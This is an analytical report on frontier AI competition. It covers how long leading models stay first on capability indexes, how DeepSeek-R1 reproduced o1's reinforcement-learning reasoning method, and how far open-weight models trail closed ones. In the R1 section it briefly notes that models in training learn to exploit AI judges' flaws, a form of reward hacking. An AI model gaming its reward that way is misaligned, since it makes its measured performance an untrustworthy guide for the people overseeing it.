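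GPT-4 was hard to match partly because it was expensive to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The estimate for Claude 2, which is much less certain, is less than a fifth of that. The billion-dollar model in Anthropic's fundraising document would have used about 10^25 operations, about half as many as OpenAI had already used for GPT-4. Rivals needed to get the money and chips before they could train a comparable model.

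GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Counting from then, OpenAI had a model of that quality for about 19 months before Anthropic released a better one.

GPT-4's long stay in first place also depended on what OpenAI released next. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built the next versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. If OpenAI had released a much better model in late 2023, GPT-4 would have lost first place sooner, even though OpenAI's lead would have grown.

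After the first rival passed GPT-4's score, Google did so in May 2024, Meta and Mistral in July, and Alibaba in September. By the end of the year, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek had also passed it, bringing the number of rival developers above GPT-4 to eight.

### Seventeen leaders since GPT-4

In July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each record-setting model had stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next-longest stays were 98 days for OpenAI's o1 and 96 for o1-mini. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

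The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but many of the new leaders replaced a model from the same company. The table groups the leaders by company, using Epoch AI's scores and release dates. When two record-setting models came out on the same day, the table includes only the better one, which probably explains why it has 16 leaders after GPT-4 instead of 17.

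| Company in first place | Leading models | From | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April 2025 | 216 |
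| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | 201 by the end of June 2026 |

Leaders began spending less time in first place for two reasons. The frontier has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, so rivals erase a lead of a given size in about half the time. Companies also began releasing smaller improvements. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, each new leader beat the last by an average of 2.3 points, about a third of GPT-4's advantage over Claude 2. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average gap between major releases fell from 213 days in the GPT-4 period to 120 days and then 51. The drop from a year in first place to seven weeks therefore overstates how much faster rivals catch up.

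Leads have stayed short since Epoch AI's July analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in first place by 16 September, when Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry published new scores. It stayed there for at least 54 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, so Fable 5.2 led by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace.

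That lead lasted about eight days. By 17 November, when Hong compared the two models on Epoch AI's office work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the leading model. OpenAI can't have developed a model in response that quickly, so the two companies must have been working towards the same level at the same time. A large advantage in points is therefore a poor guide to how long a lead will last, because a rival may already have a similar unreleased model.

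### The chance of leading for six months

These figures give a base rate, a starting estimate for any new leader before considering its particular strengths. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, which means that a leader is equally likely to lose first place in any given week, however long it has already led. If the median stay is seven weeks, the chance of still leading after t weeks is

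S(t) = 2^(−t/7)

The chance halves every seven weeks. It is 28% after 13 weeks, 8% after 26 weeks and 0.6% after a year.

The actual stays don't fit this formula well. The table contains 15 models that took first place after GPT-4 and had lost it by June 2026. If leaders faced the same risk of losing the lead every day, about a quarter of these models should have lost it within 20 days and another quarter should have kept it for more than 98, but the shortest stay was 22 days and the longest 98. A new leader seems to be fairly safe for a few weeks and then increasingly at risk, as you would expect if companies release major models every couple of months. Fable 5.2's eight days were an exception, if a rough tie counts as losing the lead.

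GPT-4 led for 352 days, though the formula gives a model less than a 1% chance of leading that long. At the time, few companies could afford to train a comparable model and frontier models were improving half as fast as they did later, so GPT-4's lead is weak evidence of how long a leader in 2026 would last. But it shows that conditions can change enough to make the recent record misleading.

Despite these problems, 8% is a reasonable estimate of a new leader's chance of lasting six months. None of the 15 later models lasted that long, and if GPT-4 is included, one in 16 did, or 6%. The formula is much less reliable for other periods. For example, it gives a new leader a 25% chance of lasting 14 weeks, but only one of the 15 later models did.

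### Near-ties

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even when the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, though each score has a 95% interval about 11 points wide. Refitting the index can also reverse the order. An earlier set of scores had Gemini 3 Pro 2 points above GPT-5.2, but the July scores have GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. With the earlier order, Gemini 3 Pro would have led for 79 days instead of 23.

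One way to reduce the effect of near-ties is to recognise a new leader only if it beats the previous one by at least 2 points, which is about seven weeks of progress. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it shows how much the result depends on tiny differences:

| What counts as a stay | Number after GPT-4 | Median | Chance of 26 weeks, if the hazard is constant | Stays that reached 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
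| A model leads until any higher score | 15 | 49 days | 8% | 0 |
| A model leads until a score at least 2 points higher | 9 | 96 days | 27% | 0 |
| A company leads until another company's model scores higher | 8, one unfinished | 78 days | 20% | 3 |

Ignoring small differences doubles the median stay in first place from seven weeks to about 14, but still no model after GPT-4 reaches six months. Among these later models, the longest stay becomes GPT-4o's, at 122 days. The median therefore depends heavily on how Epoch AI counts, but models rarely lead for half a year under either method.

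### Models lose the lead faster than companies do

Eight of the 15 models lost first place to a newer model from the same company, and all eight were OpenAI's. OpenAI was in first place about 80% of the time from February 2024 to June 2026, and three of its four periods in the lead lasted more than six months. Neither Anthropic nor Google led for as long as three months at a time.

A single base rate for all companies would therefore be misleading. The table's 20% is too low for OpenAI in those years and too high for its rivals. Globaia suggests watching whether any company can hold the frontier for more than a few weeks, but OpenAI had already done so several times.

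Near-ties also make OpenAI's record uncertain. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models' scores differ by only 0.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was the better model, Anthropic led for the next four weeks. If Fable 5 was also better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic led again from 9 June. If both are true, OpenAI's latest period in first place becomes two periods of 56 and 96 days, and only two of the ten periods that had ended by June lasted six months.

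The lead has probably moved between companies more often since then. Globaia's chart, which uses scores from November, shows 12 changes of company since GPT-4, while the table shows eight by the end of June. One of the additional changes came with Fable 5.2's arrival, but some of the others may be due to Epoch AI refitting the index.

First place on a general index also matters less to a company's business than it might seem. Cloutier and colleagues observe that Anthropic made Claude the default tool for AI-assisted programming without ever competing for the top scores on the main reasoning benchmarks of 2024–25. They estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. In their own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but users didn't find GPT-5.2 better to work with. A company can keep its customers after its model loses first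 place, for instance because it has better software around the model.

### How the three forecasts did

Sernau was right that rivals would soon match any company's best model. He also gave a good reason, that researchers kept moving between companies and taking what they knew with them. But he was wrong about who would benefit. Every model in the table of leaders is closed, and open-weight models were still about four months behind in early 2026. Google, which he thought could not win, took first place twice.

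Sernau also underestimated how much a model's size matters. In the memo, he cited a comparison in which more than half of users either preferred a small open model to ChatGPT or had no preference. But small models can do well in ordinary chat and still fail at harder work. Meta's Llama 2-70B, which came out three months after the memo and was larger than the models he described, scored 12.6 points below GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B, one of the first open-weight models to pass GPT-4, took nearly twice as much computation to train as GPT-4.

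Small models eventually caught up with GPT-4. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 beat GPT-4's score with less than a twentieth of the training computation, but by then the best model was more than 5 points further ahead. Anthropic's revenue shows that Sernau was wrong to claim that customers would not pay for restricted models.

Anthropic's forecast is harder to grade because "anyone" is ambiguous. If it includes established rivals, the forecast looks wrong so far. OpenAI overtook Google's best model of 2025 in 23 days and took about eight days to match Anthropic's best model of 2026. If Anthropic meant only companies that were not already near the front, the forecast looks more accurate. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the index since GPT-4's release. xAI used far more computation on Grok 4 than OpenAI had on GPT-4, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, but didn't reach first place.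 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four in Epoch AI's analysis.

Even that is weaker than what Anthropic predicted, because a company that stays seven months behind can still reach each level of capability soon after the leader. But the forecast is about the models that come after those of 2026, so it could still come true if current leaders use their models to speed up their research and rivals can't do the same.

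Marcus was right about the number of GPT-4-level models, since nine developers had one by the end of 2024. His prediction of little lasting advantage was right about individual models but less so about companies. OpenAI kept returning to first place, and Anthropic built a very large business while seldom having the highest-scoring model.

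## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: how a new capability was copied

OpenAI returned to first place in September 2024 with o1, a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but 130 days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and teaching it to reason added only about 5% to the computing time. This is the clearest case of a rival quickly reproducing a major advance, though DeepSeek had developed much of what it needed before o1 appeared.

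### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when told to think step by step. OpenAI then trained a model to do this well using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with o1-preview on 12 September, reports that the model learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it was stuck.

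The gains were largest in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems and o1-preview solved 45%. The full o1, which OpenAI was still preparing, solved 74%. Two graphs showed that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power, either to train the model or to let it think longer.

OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm, training data or size. It printed the model's full reasoning for a few example problems, but showed ChatGPT users only a summary. It did this partly so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable, and partly for "competitive advantage". The competitive concern was reasonable. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* points out that an ordinary model can become a competent reasoner after a fairly small amount of training on written reasoning, so anyone who could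 collect o1's reasoning could have used it as a shortcut.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first turned V3-Base into an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. The researchers told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave it no worked examples.

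A program determined the rewards by checking the model's answers. For math problems, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A separate reward of equal weight encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended. The researchers avoided using another AI model to judge these answers because a model in training tends to find and exploit a judge's flaws.

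To turn rewards into training, they used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek had published earlier in 2024. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's reward r was compared with the rest of its group to give its advantage A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73. The advantage depends on how many of the 16 are correct:

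| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | No signal | No signal |

A rare success therefore has a much stronger effect than a routine one. The usual alternative to GRPO trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average score.

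The base model matters so much because a model that never finds the right answer has nothing to learn from (see the bottom row of the table). Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes the same point. V3-Base began with a success rate of 15.6% on the AIME. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, it has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If it solves the question only 1% of the time, the chance is 15%. Guo and colleagues also tried the method on much smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but those models' AIME scores barely improved.

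R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no demonstrations of either. These behaviors drew on V3-Base's training text, which already contained a lot of written reasoning.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, partly because it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. To make R1, the researchers went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

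1. They fine-tuned it on thousands of readable solutions, which they made by selecting correct answers from R1-Zero and rewriting them.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
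4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning. For general requests, they had to use AI judges of helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit the judges if they continued for longer.

The first round of reinforcement learning had produced most of the mathematical ability, and these later stages added only two points to R1-Zero's AIME score. They improved answers to ordinary requests much more, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests such answers, from 25% to 88%.

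### R1's scores and its cost

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January as "on par with OpenAI-o1". These are some of the scores, with those for both versions of o1 taken from OpenAI's own reports:

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
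| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI counted eleven scores that DeepSeek gave for both R1 and the December version of o1, and o1 did better on six. Two of those six reported the same Codeforces result in different ways, so o1 led on five of ten separate results. But companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall. R1's weak result on obscure facts fits that view, since practice at reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned.

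How long the copying took depends on the test. Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview, released before the end of 2024, solved 50% of the AIME problems, which beat o1-preview in mathematics, but scored only 54.5% on the science questions. *Reasoning Revealed* describes R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of DeepSeek's model, as comparable to o1-preview. But Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind o1 on their own combination of tests. By their measure, open-weight models did not close the gap until an updated R1 came out in May 2025, 258 days after o1-preview.

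R1's low cost attracted as much attention as its scores. DeepSeek's figures assume that renting one of its chips costs $2 an hour:

| Training | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The widely quoted figure of $294,000 covers only the last three rows. The full total is about $5.9 million, but neither figure includes staff, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes earlier research and experiments from V3's cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. An estimate that includes the research behind V3 could be that high without contradicting DeepSeek, and Epoch AI found no evidence that the company had understated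 the cost of the training run itself.

The final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours, or less than 12 of the 130 days, leaving the rest for experiments, preparing data and testing. A company that had already done that work and had a base model as good as V3 could have followed o1 much sooner. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

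### Three ways to catch up with less computing power

DeepSeek is what Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls a compute-poor company, with perhaps a tenth of a leader's computing power. Such a company can try to catch up by inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the company more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

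A company with less computing power than the leader can pass it only by inventing something the leader doesn't have. If both use the same method, the one with more computing power will usually build the better model. Training on another model's answers has a similar limit, because the new model mostly learns what the other can already do. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and at the usual pace the frontier rises by about 3.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time.

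The argument doesn't apply to a rival with as much computing power as the leader, because such a rival can copy a method and then use it on a larger scale. Google had plenty of computing power, and its reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took first place from o1 in March 2025. Copying can still help a poorer company make a later breakthrough by leaving it more money for original research.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with little computing power will invent faster. Scarcity pushes them towards efficient methods such as GRPO, but testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of it, developed modern language models and reasoning models. The leaders also pay more, with a junior researcher earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

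Copying methods is easier because researchers talk, publish and change jobs. The leaders benefit from this too, especially when a follower is as open as DeepSeek. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, said almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably helps followers most. Guo and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47% of the AIME problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 73% when they fine-tuned it on 800,000 of the examples they had made for R1. Those examples contained about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of V3's training text. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power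 a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold if the follower's model has to match the original across a wide range of work.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Fortune (2025) reported that soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, which would have broken OpenAI's terms of service. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3-Base's training text included web pages with many answers from those models, but said it had not added them deliberately.

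DeepSeek couldn't have collected o1's full reasoning from ChatGPT, because OpenAI hid it. DeepSeek also applied its method to an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, too early to have learned from o1. The resulting model solved 22% of the AIME problems, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method therefore works without OpenAI's reasoning, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek used none of OpenAI's outputs. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper and reached a similar conclusion, partly because other groups had got good results with the same method. By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling Claude.

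R1 was far easier to copy than o1. DeepSeek showed users R1's full reasoning, published the training method and chose a licence that allowed anyone to distil the model. Within weeks, Hugging Face and others were trying to recreate the parts DeepSeek had not released, according to Fortune (2025). Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits R1 with a wave of similar releases by other Chinese companies.

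### Why it helps to know that something works

A company can benefit from a rival's breakthrough without learning any technical details. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $40 million if it succeeded. If the company thinks the chance of success is 10%, the project is worth $4 million on average, so the company should reject it. If a rival then shows that the idea works, the company might raise its estimate to 70%, which makes the project worth $28 million on average. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners ran after one showed it was possible.

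OpenAI's announcement showed that reasoning models were possible and that more computing power produced better results. It also named reinforcement learning as the method. DeepSeek still had a lot to work out. Its researchers tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search method like the one Google DeepMind had used to master Go, but neither worked well enough. They also published these failures, which saved other companies some of the same effort.

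In an earlier example from biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any previous system. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came close to reproducing it. Their system scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used about half as much computation.

It is impossible to tell how much o1 sped up DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek had published GRPO before o1 appeared, and Epoch AI found that the company had developed most of R1's other ingredients gradually during 2024. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The 130 days between the two releases could be longer or shorter than the time it took to copy the idea.

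### How quickly rivals matched other advances

The table makes the same comparison for four other advances. A match is the first later model from another developer to do at least as well on the same measure. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, which Cloutier and colleagues count as a match although it scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index for GPT-4 and for GPT-4o's first match, a gold-medal score for the olympiad, and Cloutier and colleagues' tests for the rest. The wait for Claude 3 Opus ends at its public release on 4 March 2024, four days after the date in Epoch AI's data.

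| Advance | First model | First match by another company | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ability in exams and programming | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 356 days | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 497 days |
| Similar ability in a cheaper, faster model | OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38 days | DeepSeek-V3, 227 days |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An unreleased OpenAI model, July 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, 2 days | DeepSeekMath-V2, 131 days |
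| Reliable work as a coding and research agent | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 17 days | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, about 146 days |

The matches after 2 and 17 days, like GPT-6.2 Astra's match of Claude Fable 5.2, came too soon to result from copying. Open-weight developers had more time to learn from the leaders, so their matches are a better guide to how long copying takes. The two most recent open-weight matches took between four and five months, about as long as R1 took.

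Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading model has halved with each new period of AI development. They base this on only three periods, and the result depends on which model they treat as the leader. In the latest period, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests.

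The table also makes catching up look faster than it is, because it includes only advances that rivals are known to have matched. Half of its four company matches came within 17 days. If six other advances had gone unmatched for more than a year, the median wait across all ten would be over a year, but the table would look the same. A fair estimate would require listing new capabilities as they appear, before anyone knows which ones rivals will match.

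## Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3: how far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Thirty-seven days later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Fable 5 at building web pages. Overall, K3 was about as capable as the best closed models of four to six months earlier, although Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had "reset the AI race overnight". Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from under two months to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

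### What K3 matched and what it didn't

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot divided the model into 896 "expert" sub-networks and runs only 16 at a time to limit costs, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

The company published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks older, on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics. Other testers filled some of those gaps:

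| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, rated by people | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 39% | Up to nearly 90% |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

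The web-page ratings and mathematics scores come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks in its index. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) puts K3's cost at roughly a fifth of Fable 5's.

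The last two rows come from government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed well below the best US models but above GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

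scaling01 used the first results to calculate a preliminary score for K3 of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 about 5 points below Fable 5 and between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot announced it, or 6.1 months behind using smooth trend lines instead of individual releases. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* gives a similar estimate based on judgement, with a minimum of four months and a median guess of six.

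### A lag that grows every day

Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which suits comparisons over time better than the Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Raschka measures the backward-looking gap, counting from the day a public closed model first scored at least as high.

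K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) confused the two figures and reported that Moonshot had caught up "within 93 days".

The best open-weight model's lag grows by a day each day and falls only when a better open-weight model is released. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which puts it level with the frontier on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If no other open-weight model passed K3 in the meantime, the lag had reached 194 days by 3 November, and K3.1 Pro cut it to 64 days on 4 November.

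If each new open-weight leader starts L days behind and the next one arrives R days later, the average lag is

average lag = L + R/2

With a lag of 64 days at release and 100 days between releases, as between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the lag averages 114 days. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a lag 50 days shorter than averaging over the whole period, though both figures are correct.

Raschka's figures also give an upper limit on how long Fable 5 stayed ahead of open-weight models. No closed model had scored 337 before Fable 5.1, so Fable 5's score must have been lower than K3.1 Pro's. An open-weight model had therefore passed Fable 5 by 4 November, at most 148 days after Fable 5's release. That limit is close to the 130 days R1 took to follow o1-preview and the 146 days Kimi K2.6 took to match Claude Opus 4.5.

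By then Anthropic was five days from releasing Fable 5.2, which scores 368. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December. It scores 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

### The estimates side by side

Government evaluations of open-weight models have found lags of four to eight months. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

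Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, favours open models but reached a figure similar to Epoch AI's. It fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its most recent estimates, including one for cybersecurity and one for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

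| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models and the frontier on the ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models and the US frontier on the ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's combined measure | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models on the ECI, average since January | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
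| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | K3 on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models' time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
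| Raschka | December 2026 | K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Why they disagree

The estimated lag depends most on the choice of tests. K3's lag was more than three times as long on the ECI as on the Intelligence Index, although scaling01 used the same method for both. Agent work and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at both. The ECI also includes advanced mathematics, where K3 was weak, and accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

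The gap also depends on whether developers can see a benchmark's questions. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. Each figure is the time between the first closed model to pass a given score, such as 50%, and the first open-weight model to do so.

The likely reason is benchmark-specific tuning. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. The gap may be even wider on real work, because tasks that resemble any benchmark, public or private, are easier to train for than the rest of a job.

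Part of the difference may come from flaws in the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a faulty setup on those servers can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks. If that raised its scores, closed models appeared to reach each level earlier than they really did, which makes the gap on private benchmarks look too long.

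A looser definition of a match shortens the estimated lag. For its May estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. It counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher raised the average lag from four months to six.

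Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months, but its 8-point gap would equal almost seven months at the usual pace of progress. The looser rule also explains most of this difference, and unusually fast progress at the frontier could account for the rest.

The estimated lag also depends on whether it is measured for Chinese models or for open-weight ones. Until mid-2024, the best Chinese models were further behind than the best open-weight models from elsewhere, such as Meta's Llama, so an average that starts in 2023 gives a longer lag for Chinese models. Since mid-2024, the leading models in the two groups have been almost the same.

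A single model's lag can vary by test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, but on the simulated network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. CAISI's eight-month estimate also covers subjects other than cybersecurity. None of these estimates includes unreleased models.

### Is the lag halving?

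Cloutier and colleagues claim that the catch-up time halves with each period of AI development. They base this on three catch-up times: 497 days after GPT-4, 258 days after o1-preview and 146 days after Claude Opus 4.5.

The pattern depends on the middle figure, which measures the wait until the updated R1 of May 2025. Raschka counts the original R1 instead, which makes the waits 497, 130 and 146 days, so the lag fell sharply once and has risen since. If the last period starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the final wait is six months.

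Results on the 17 benchmarks fit the second version. The lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's average also rose, from three months to four, though the two figures cover periods of very different lengths.

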